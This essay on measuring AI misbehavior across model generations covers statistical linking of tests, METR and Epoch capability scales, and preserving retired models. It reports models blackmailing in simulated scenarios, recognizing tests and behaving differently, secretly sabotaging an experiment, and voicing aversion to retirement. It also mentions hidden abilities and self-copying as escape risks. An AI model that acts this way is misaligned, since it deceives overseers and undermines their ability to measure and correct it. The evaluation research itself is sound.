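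| It recognizes the test | More realistic versions, or suppressing recognition inside the model | Its rate rises as recognition falls |
| It misbehaves in other ways | Scenarios that make other harmful acts possible | It avoids blackmail but does something else |
| It can't carry out the act | Direct instructions to do it | It fails even when told to |

Inability is unlikely to explain the low scores, since blackmail takes only an email and Opus 4 did it easily. There is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and recognized the test, so its score alone is weak evidence of a general improvement. Opus 4.5's score of zero is stronger evidence, because that model was not trained on such scenarios and also did better in other situations. The simulated experiment still revealed a different problem.

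A rewritten scenario may be as recognizable as the original, so a low misbehavior rate on it doesn't rule out that the model recognized the test. Rewriting can also change behavior for reasons unrelated to contamination. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a 24-point difference in sycophancy scores depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question. Testers should therefore also run both versions on an older model to measure the effect of the new wording.

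Testers also need a way to check whether a test version meant to be more realistic actually is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Similar rates are encouraging, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

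### What a frozen suite can still show

These problems weaken good results more than bad ones. Anthropic left the full results of the blackmail suite out of its card for Haiku 4.5 because the model recognized the tests so often. Anthropic didn't trust the nearly perfect score as evidence of safety, but it still ran the suite and said that "poor performance on this suite would be concerning".

A frozen suite is therefore still useful as an alarm. Contamination and awareness usually lower a measured rate, so a rise despite them is hard to dismiss. The newer model may be more capable rather than more willing to misbehave, but it still exposes users to harm that the older model didn't cause. The alarm can also be false, if awareness of the test caused the rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the simulated experiment more often than any other model, and it also suspected a test most often,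 in 12 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out a connection, although the model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, which is weak evidence against one.

Running an old model and a newer one on a new test avoids some of these problems. If testers write the test after both models have finished training, neither can have learned its items. Testers can also include newly discovered kinds of misbehavior and use the latest methods to make the test realistic, though the newer model may still be better at recognizing that it is a test.

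Capability remains a problem because an old chatbot may be unable to use the tools a new test requires. Testers can partly correct for this by instructing each model to carry out the harmful act, as in SHADE-Arena, and comparing the models only on the cases both can complete. But this leaves out the acts only the newer model can perform, which may include the most dangerous ones.

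## Can results from different tests be put on one scale?

If nobody ran an old model on a new test before the model was retired, statisticians can sometimes estimate its rate of misbehavior on that test. Exam boards have a similar problem, because students take a different exam each year. They deal with it by linking, a statistical conversion that puts results from different tests on one scale. Linking needs an anchor, something that both rounds of testing have in common.

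Exam boards usually compare exams from different years by repeating some questions. Suppose this year's exam repeats 20 of last year's questions. If the new students do better on those 20, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the rest of the exam is probably harder. AI testers can repeat questions too, but they can also run the same model on both tests. A student may learn from the first exam, but an unchanged model snapshot retains nothing between runs, so the difference between its two results indicates how much harsher one test is, at least for that model.

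### Estimating the missing rate

The simplest method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a test-taker's traits and a question's difficulty to the chance of each answer. In the one-parameter version, adapted to misbehavior, the chance that a model misbehaves on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to misbehave and b is how hard the item is to fail. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The formula can also be written as

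ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of misbehavior. Under this formula, switching to a harsher test raises every model's log-odds by the same amount. Treating a whole test as one item is an approximation, but it makes the calculation easy to follow.

Here again is the invented example of two models and two tests, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
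| Old model | 40% (−0.41) | unknown |
| New model | 10% (−2.20) | 35% (−0.62) |

The new model took both tests, so it is the anchor. Its log-odds of misbehavior are 1.58 higher on the new test than on the old one. Adding 1.58 to the old model's log-odds of −0.41 on the old test gives 1.17, or a rate of about 76% on the new test. On this estimate, the new model misbehaves less than half as often as the old one would, although the raw rates fell only from 40% to 35%. Unlike simple scaling, which gave 140%, this method can't produce a rate above 100%.

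If each of the three known rates comes from 300 cases, chance alone puts the 95% interval for the estimate at roughly 66% to 84%. That interval assumes the formula is right, and the formula makes a strong assumption about how sharply each test separates models. The two-parameter version relaxes it by adding a slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On the old test, the two models are 1.79 apart in log-odds. If the new test's slope is half the old one's, they are 0.90 apart on the new test, and the old model's predicted rate there is 57%. If the slope is twice the old one's, the predicted rate is 95%. Testers can't estimate the slope from one model run on both tests. They need at least two such models, with clearly different tendencies to misbehave.

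### Anchors that fail

Saturation makes the problem worse. If the new model had no failures in 300 trials on the old test, the log-odds of its observed failure rate would be minus infinity, so there would be no finite gap to add. Testers could instead use the 95% upper bound of about 1%, which has log-odds of −4.60. The gap between the tests would then be at least 3.98, and the old model's predicted rate would be at least about 97%. If the new model's true rate on the old test were 0.1%, the prediction would be 99.7%.

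Very little evidence supports a prediction that the old model would fail almost every case. The prediction relies on a bound and on the assumption that the same gap applies to a model that fails often and to one that never fails. A third model that sometimes fails both tests would be a much better anchor. Testers therefore need to run the old and new tests together before the old one saturates.

Anthropic published results for four models against both of Gray Swan's automated attackers, which try to hijack coding agents. These results can show how well the one-parameter formula works. If the formula held, the gap in log-odds between the attackers would be the same for every model. The table shows the gap for each model and what a tester would have predicted for Claude Opus 5 using only that model to link the two attackers' results.

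| Model used as the link | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Gap in log-odds | Predicted rate for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 4.4 | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 4.1 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.6 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 5.9 | (measured: 91%) |

All three predictions are too low, and the one based on Fable 5.1 is off by 65 points. Fable 5.1 is unusual because a filter sent many of its requests to an older model, but a tester with only one shared model could not have known that it was unusual. With four shared models, the tester can leave one out, predict its result from the others and measure the error.

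### The 1986 reading anomaly

Shared items can also mislead. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a recurring US survey of what schoolchildren know. The 1986 results suggested that reading had worsened substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). NAEP officials couldn't explain such a large drop in two years and delayed reporting the results.

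An expert panel then blamed changes in the test's design and administration, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Most members thought the changes might have particularly hurt poorer students and so lowered the average. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real.

NAEP tested students again in 1988 to check the apparent drop in 1986 reading scores. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the new analysis found that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably arose because the assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) similarly attributes part of it to changes in the order and context of the questions. Students answered the shared questions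 differently, though the wording was not the cause. NAEP never fully understood the 1986 results and left them out of its report on long-term trends.

The final report on the anomaly, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), gives the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommends that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments. Education Week's *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) had already reported that NAEP's new contract required extensive field testing of any new design.

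Following the rule strictly would have meant keeping the same test forever, even as schools changed what they taught. Zwick calls this conflict one of NAEP's basic dilemmas. NAEP responded by running two assessments side by side. The long-term trend assessment keeps its content and procedures largely the same, while the main assessment changes with the curriculum and testing methods.

AI testers can make the same mistake as NAEP if they copy old items into a new harness and assume the items still work as before. Adding a policy to the prompt more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on OpenAI's office tasks, a much larger effect than many of the changes testers hope to detect. But AI testers can check for such effects more easily than NAEP could, by running one model snapshot on the shared items in both harnesses before they publish any trend.

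### METR's time horizons

METR ran this kind of check when it revised its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon, a measure of capability, is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, but METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the changes in its estimates and attributed most of the rest to the new tasks and chance.

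| Model | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. The estimates are uncertain, and most of the new ones lie within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

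*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason for the large changes in GPT-4's estimated horizon. It applies item response theory to 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. GPT-4's horizon falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate could shift the estimate by several minutes, a large percentage of such a short horizon.

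METR made new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leading models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the harness. METR kept its old estimates for those three models and combined them with the new ones to draw a trend from 2019. The old estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from substitute models, because OpenAI had already shut down the originals.

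The doubling time of this combined trend is still 196 days, but this is only partly reassuring because the earliest three points could not change. METR ran the new tasks on one early version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI deprecated them, but had to use the old software.

Other analyses suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's change of tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time than any of these variations, shifting the post-2023 estimate by about 20%.

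Saturation is making the choice of method more important. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had introduced new, harder tasks by then, which may explain some of the difference from earlier doubling times.

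### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by combining scores they have already received on many benchmarks, so the old models don't have to be rerun. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the two-parameter formula, but applied it to whole benchmarks instead of individual items, and to capability instead of the tendency to misbehave.

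No model needs a score on every benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on a harder set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GPT-4o mini connects Llama 2-70B to GPT-5 because it shares a benchmark with each. This connection is weak by itself, because GPT-4o mini scored near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of the other, but the index uses many such connections at once.

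The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. Because Epoch fits all the data together, an old model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. The table compares two versions of the index, one with models up to September 2025 and one with models up to at least August 2026.

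| Model | Earlier version | Later version | 90% interval, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 2 | 119.9 | 119.5 | 113.4 to 123.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Falcon-180B | 114.0 | 111.7 | 103.6 to 118.6 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 |

The largest change in the table is 3.3 points, for Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so this change equals about three months of recent progress. The scores of the three closed models changed by half a point or less. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that measure, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 rose by a tenth of a doubling in Epoch's index, while METR's revision lowered it by about six tenths of a doubling.

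Epoch's values for old models may be stable mainly because those models have few new scores. The values are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-4 is more than 9 points wide, equivalent to nearly two doublings of the time horizon. Epoch's and METR's series are no longer independent checks on each other, because Epoch now includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks.

Epoch's way of handling revised tests would also be useful for tests of misbehavior. The first version of FrontierMath's main set had an error rate of 43%. Epoch rescaled those scores and entered the corrected version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. A developer that changes a misbehavior test could likewise give the new version its own name and estimate how much harsher it is, instead of continuing the old series.

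However, a misbehavior index built this way would soon run short of data. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information for placing a model on the scale. Many leading models misbehave in fewer than 10% of cases on most of the tests in their system cards, so they might not qualify.

### How many scales does misbehavior need?

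Epoch's index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. On a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. They did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images, where Gemini models did better. Still, the single number predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

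Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether the same approach works for safety. Five of their eight benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover excessive refusal of harmless requests, health questions that are harmful in context, and truthfulness. They gave 192 models 5,255 items, with one answer per item, and graded the answers by each benchmark's own method. They then fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately and examined how the models' results were related across benchmarks.

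The one-parameter formula was too simple because it assumes that every item in a benchmark separates the models equally sharply. Statistical tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, and within each one, some items separated the models about ten times as sharply as others. One criterion that heavily penalizes extra parameters favored the simpler formula on seven of the eight, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the large differences between items.

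A single safety scale didn't fit well either. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team describes the three as follows:

- Refusal strictness is the tendency to refuse, whether the request is harmful or only looks harmful.
- Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm covers two benchmarks that didn't fit with the other refusal tests, although models that do well on it also tend to be strict (a correlation of 0.65).

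The evidence for at least two traits is strong, but the third is less certain, since some of the team's criteria favored two.

These results help show which tests can be linked. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, have a correlation of 0.89, so a model's score on one is a good guide to its score on the other. But models that score well on either tend to score badly on the test of excessive refusal. Another refusal benchmark has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. If testers linked those two on a single safety scale, they would expect a model that improved on one to improve on the other, when it would be more likely to decline.

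The study also found that short tests can replace long ones for some purposes. Three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the full set, estimated the three traits more accurately than random items did, though the advantage was tiny for contextual harm. For three of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough if a program chose each one based on the model's previous answers, and the error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

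Short tests make it easier to collect anchor results from a model before it is retired. They can also show whether an anchor has changed. One hosted model's results on TruthfulQA differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of the items, while ordinary variation would have produced differences on about 2%. Anyone using that model to link two tests would have mistaken a change in the model for a difference between the tests.

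For long-run comparisons, the study's main limitation is how the team checked the short tests. It held back a random quarter of the models, so both groups included old and new ones. A long-run link has to work for models that don't exist when testers choose the items, and the team didn't test this. The study also had few models for this kind of analysis. The 25 AdvBench items that seemed to separate one half of the models best kept only 28% of that power on the other half without a statistical correction, and 68% with one.

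The eight benchmarks also leave out much of the misbehavior that worries developers. None of them tests sycophancy or reckless actions by agents, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular errors, not whether it deliberately deceives. Adding tests for these behaviors could well reveal more traits. OpenAI has already reported changes in opposite directions, with gpt-5-main less sycophantic than GPT-4o but significantly worse on two kinds of forbidden content.

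Suppose the old test in the invented example measures deception and the new one measures recklessness. The developer trained the new model to deceive less, which lowered the deception rate from 40% to 10%, but did nothing about recklessness. The old model's true rate on the new test could then be 35%, the same as the new model's. The one-parameter formula would still predict 76%, and anyone who relied on it would credit the developer with a reduction in recklessness that never happened.

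Keeping separate scales for deception, sycophancy and recklessness avoids this mistake, but each scale needs its own anchors. An overall score would then require deciding how much each kind of misbehavior matters. Suppose a model's rate of deception falls from 40% to 10% while its rate of reckless actions rises from 20% to 40%. With equal weights, the average falls from 30% to 25%. If recklessness counts twice as much as deception, the average rises from about 27% to 30%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report distinct traits separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

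## What would it take to keep retired models and rerun old tests?

Linking estimates a rate that nobody measured. If someone keeps the old model in working order, testers can measure that rate directly. But "preserving a model" can mean any of four things, and each makes different comparisons possible again.

| What somebody preserves | What testers can do with it | Comparison it restores |
|---|---|---|
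| Transcripts of past tests | Grade the old answers again and give a new model the same items | Both models on the old test, under one grader |
| The weights | Nothing immediately, but later runs remain possible | None by itself |
| A working system that can run the weights | The company can give the old model new tests | Both models on the new test, as reported by the company |
| Access for outsiders | Other testers can do the same | Both models on the new test, independently checked |

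In the invented example of two models and two tests, testers can use transcripts to check the old model's 40% rate on the old test, but they have to run the old model to measure its rate on the new one.

### What companies have promised

The firmest promise comes from Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), in which the company pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as it exists. It also pledged to interview each model when deprecating it and to store the transcript with an analysis of how the model was used.

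The commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to run the models again or let anyone else run them. It also doesn't cover the system prompts, filters, tools and serving software used with each model, or the transcripts of its safety tests. Anthropic calls the commitment a small, low-cost first step. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company had gone beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, although he assumed it had already been keeping the weights.

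Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published that February, all paying users of claude.ai could still talk to the model, and developers could request API access, which Anthropic said it would grant liberally. Opus 3 came out in March 2024, so a tester with this access in December 2026 can run new tests on a 33-month-old Claude model. The oldest Claude model on the standard API is 14 months old.

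Testers need API access more than the chat product, because they have to control the system prompt and tools. Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model. A reference model doesn't need to be well liked, and one that often deceived users would be at least as useful.

OpenAI's best-known statement about preserving models is an informal post by chief executive Sam Altman. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, he wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as LatestLY reported. The post covers only GPT-4 and gives no date for access. OpenAI says only that paid capacity after a model's shutdown may be possible "in some cases". The company has released the weights of some models, including GPT-2 and gpt-oss-120b, but not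 those of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

xAI has released the weights of models that it had already replaced, which gives outsiders the most freedom. It did this with Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported that Musk also promised Grok 3 within six months. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). In May, xAI retired Grok 3 from its API and began sending requests for it to Grok 4.3. A summary of a Reddit discussion, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, indicates that the weights were still unreleased about a year after the first promise. A company that intends to release a model's weights could avoid such a gap by doing so before it closes the API.

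Google and Meta have released weights for their Gemma and Llama families, but Google has not released those of its Gemini models. Anthropic had released no open-weight models by July 2026, as Masnick (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

### The cost of an occasional run

Anthropic's main argument for retiring models is cost. Mowshowitz notes that the company has to pay for machines and also needs engineers to keep each model compatible with its systems. It could load a model only on request instead of keeping machines ready, but that is slow. He didn't know how large these costs were, but thought access to major models would be worth providing even if it were slow and expensive.

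Testers can wait for access to a retired model, since they might need it for only two days, twice a year, and can book those days months ahead. According to *AWS Bedrock Pricing 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Atonement Licensing, dedicated capacity on Amazon's Bedrock service costs $21 to $63 an hour per model unit, the block in which Amazon sells it. Running one unit costs $184,000 to $552,000 for a year and $1,000 to $3,000 for two days. A large model may need several units, but running them all year would still cost about 180 times as much as running them for two days.

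Testers can also estimate the price of a test run from the tokens it uses. Suppose a frozen suite has 2,000 chat cases, each run four times, and 200 agent scenarios, each run five times. Each chat run uses 500 input tokens and 700 output tokens. Each agent run takes 20 steps and uses 200,000 input tokens, because the agent rereads its growing transcript at every step, plus 10,000 output tokens. The grader reads every transcript and writes a 300-token verdict on each.

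Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one indication of what continued access to an old model might cost. Amazon's customers could use it for an extended period after its normal service ended. From December 2025, the rate was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the technical blog Barking Iguana.

| Part of the run | Transcripts | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
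| Chat cases | 8,000 | 4 million | 5.6 million | $192 |
| Agent scenarios | 1,000 | 200 million | 10 million | $1,500 |
| Grading | 9,000 | 36 million | 2.7 million | $297 |
| Total | | 240 million | 18.3 million | $1,989 |

The estimate of about $2,000 depends mostly on the length of the agent transcripts. At xAI's listed prices for Grok 4.3, $1.25 and $2.50 per million tokens, the same work would cost about $350. The estimate includes $1.50 per agent run, which is close to the upper end of the cost of Li and colleagues' test of rule-breaking agents. Their cost works out at $0.90 to $1.50 per run, including judging. The tested model has to write 15.6 million tokens, so finishing in two days requires an average of 90 tokens a second, which a server that handles many requests at once should manage easily.

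Running twenty retired models for two days twice a year would cost $40,000 to $121,000 a year per unit of capacity at Atonement Licensing's prices. Keeping all twenty available continuously would cost $3.7 million to $11 million. Anthropic's argument about cost is therefore much stronger against permanent public service than against occasional testing. In a testing program, though, staff time could easily cost more than computing, especially if engineers have to repair the software before each run.

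Current rules make such occasional use difficult. AWS doesn't let customers start new dedicated capacity for a model due for retirement, and customers who don't use the model for 15 days may lose access. A group that tests twice a year would have to send a request every two weeks to be sure of keeping access. The extended period that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had applies only to models launched before September 7, 2026, and Barking Iguana notes that AWS documents no equivalent for later ones.

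The advocacy and research group Anima objects to the restriction on dedicated capacity. It argues that Amazon can start dedicated machines from a stored image when a customer pays for them, with little work for Anthropic. Anima also points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in high demand when Anthropic retired it, so the retirement may not have saved money. This second argument is weaker, because a profitable old model may still occupy chips that would earn more running a new one, and it has little relevance to a two-day test.

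### Getting an old model to run again

According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, running a model once a month takes negligible computing power, but costs rise if its old software is hard to install. Running the weights requires code that matches the model's design, a tokenizer that splits text into the same pieces as before, and libraries that work with the available chips.

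Engineers can store most of the software as a container, a package that includes a program and everything it depends on. A container made in 2024 should start in 2030 if compatible chips still exist. If they don't, somebody has to adapt the code to new chips, and the adapted version may behave slightly differently. Chips round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may change too.

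Testers therefore can't expect a restored model to repeat its old answers word for word, even at a temperature of zero, but they can check whether it misbehaves at the same rate. Before the model is retired, they run a control set on the original system and save the results, then run the same set on the restored system. If the model misbehaves about 20% of the time, 1,400 responses from each system give a 95% margin of error of 3 percentage points on the difference, assuming the responses are independent. A larger gap means the restored system isn't a reliable substitute for the original.

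The check only works if somebody runs the control set before the model's weights go into storage. For models Anthropic has already stored, testers would have to rely on whatever transcripts survive. Engineers also need to store the weights at their original precision, since a container can't restore digits lost to rounding.

### Should a company be able to destroy a model?

In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the most direct objection to keeping weights. He accepts that researchers need old models for comparative studies, but he worries that a model could turn out, some time after release, to be extremely dangerous, for example because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Tests before release may miss such an ability, since a capable model might hide it, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months. He argues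 that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights is reckless because somebody could steal them or the AI could copy itself elsewhere. He therefore thinks a company shouldn't promise to keep a model it may need to destroy.

One of Häggström's readers suggested moving the dangerous model to a maximum-security site with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for deletion. This would guard against remote theft and escape, but an insider could still copy the disk. *Model weight preservation*, a post on Meditations on Digital Minds, draws a more moderate conclusion from Häggström's argument: companies should qualify their promises to preserve weights.

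An exception for severe danger would do very little harm to long-run comparison. The most useful reference models are older ones that millions of people have already used, and the dangerous abilities Häggström has in mind are more likely in the newest models. A company could misuse the exception to get rid of an embarrassing model, so it should have to record its reasons and get an outside body to confirm them. It could also keep the model's transcripts, since they can't be run the way a model can.

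Ordinary theft is a weaker objection to keeping an old model than to keeping a new one. A stolen copy loses value as better models become available, and a copy in offline storage is harder to reach than one that customers use every day. But an old model's design may still reveal trade secrets, which Mowshowitz considers reason enough for Anthropic not to publish its retired weights.

Old models also have known flaws, including weaker defenses against people who want harmful help. Anima replies that anyone can already download open models with their refusals removed. It adds that serious attacks depend on capability, citing a 2025 hacking campaign that relied on the latest version of Claude's coding tools to target about thirty organizations. This is a good answer on misuse, but it doesn't address harm to the model's own users, such as flattery that reinforces a delusion, which doesn't require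 a very capable model. Allowing only researchers to use old models largely solves that problem, and Anima suggests this as an alternative to full retirement, with monitoring and limits on use.

### Restricted access and independent custodians

Some of the strongest pressure to keep old models comes from people concerned for the models themselves. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement. Anima wants the public to keep access to these models, and counts a cumbersome approval process as a partial deprecation. Measuring misbehavior requires much less access. A company can reject the case for model welfare entirely and still let a dozen research groups book a retired model for two days.

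Preserving the weights is harder if the company fails, because Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz suggests committing in advance to have somebody else take over the weights until they are safe to release. Software buyers already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a third party holds a program's source code and gives it to the buyer if the supplier goes out of business.

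A custodian could also do the testing. According to Anima, representatives of Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have offered to help set up a foundation to preserve models while protecting trade secrets. A foundation run by advocates for AI models might not be the best judge of how often those models misbehave. A government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models, would be a more natural choice, though its funding and priorities can change with the government.

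Who runs the model also affects whether the test items stay secret. A company that runs the model sees the items and could train later models on them, but a custodian would need the weights to run it instead. A reasonable compromise is for the company to run public items on its own machines, while a high-security custodian holds a few old models and runs the secret items on them. The company would have least to lose from handing over its oldest models, which also extend the record furthest back.

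### What archived answers can do

Saved answers are much cheaper to keep than a working model. Stanford NLP (2024) hosts the results of HELM, the public benchmark mentioned earlier, including a run of AIR-Bench 2024, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The run tested `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired. The run's files, dated June 4, 2024, contain the test items, the requests sent to the model, its answers, the score for each item and the run's settings. They total about 250 megabytes.

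These files allow a comparison across more than three years. A tester can give the same items to a model from 2026, using the recorded settings where the new model still accepts them, and have one current grader judge both sets of answers. The file of displayed answers is 31 megabytes, or at most about 8 million tokens, so having a grader read it at Grok 4.3's price would cost around $10, plus the cost of the questions and the grading instructions. The files also include the original scores, so the tester can measure how much stricter or more lenient the new grader is.

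However, the files can't show how the snapshot would have responded to prompts outside AIR-Bench. They can't show whether different wording would have avoided a refusal, how the snapshot would have replied to a second message, or what it would have done with tools. The new model's training data may also include AIR-Bench, which was public by the time of the stored run.

People who need such archives may not know they exist. In October 2026, someone on the OpenAI Developer Community forum asked for archived outputs and benchmark data from this exact snapshot. The request had no replies as of mid-November. A public index of stored runs, searchable by snapshot, would be a cheap improvement.

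Universities face the same issue with their own research. UT Dallas tells users in its *CometAI Deprecated Model List* that outputs from withdrawn models remain valid, but that users can no longer reproduce those outputs on its AI service. If a research group saves its full transcripts, other people can at least check how the group graded them.

### What the law requires developers to keep

None of the three main sets of rules on record-keeping for advanced AI requires a developer to preserve a model's weights.

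| Rules | What developers must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Detailed records of their safety work | 10 years |
| California's SB 53 | Full versions of safety documents they published with redactions | 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full versions of safety documents they published with redactions | 5 years |

The two state laws cover less than they might appear to. Under SB 53, a developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. This rule doesn't protect a transcript that was never part of such a document.

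According to Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. This duty applies only while the weights exist, so a company that deleted a retired model wouldn't break the rule.

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, came closer to requiring useful records. According to the National Law Review, it required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to replicate the tests. It also required them to keep unredacted safety protocols while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

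The RAISE Act's requirement for replicable test records may not have survived its amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the amended law's safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, with the same five-year rule for redacted information. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, defines "model weight", but the definition doesn't create a duty to keep the weights. Even the original requirement would have been incomplete, since nobody can replicate a test on a model that no longer runs.

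The EU Code has the longest retention period, but its records are for regulators, and outside researchers have no general right to see them. Regulators could help considerably by making a small change to any of these rules, requiring developers to keep the complete transcripts of published safety tests. This would cost little and avoid the security problems of storing weights.

### A minimal program

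The following program would let testers compare models over many years without keeping every model available. Most of its steps have at least a partial precedent.

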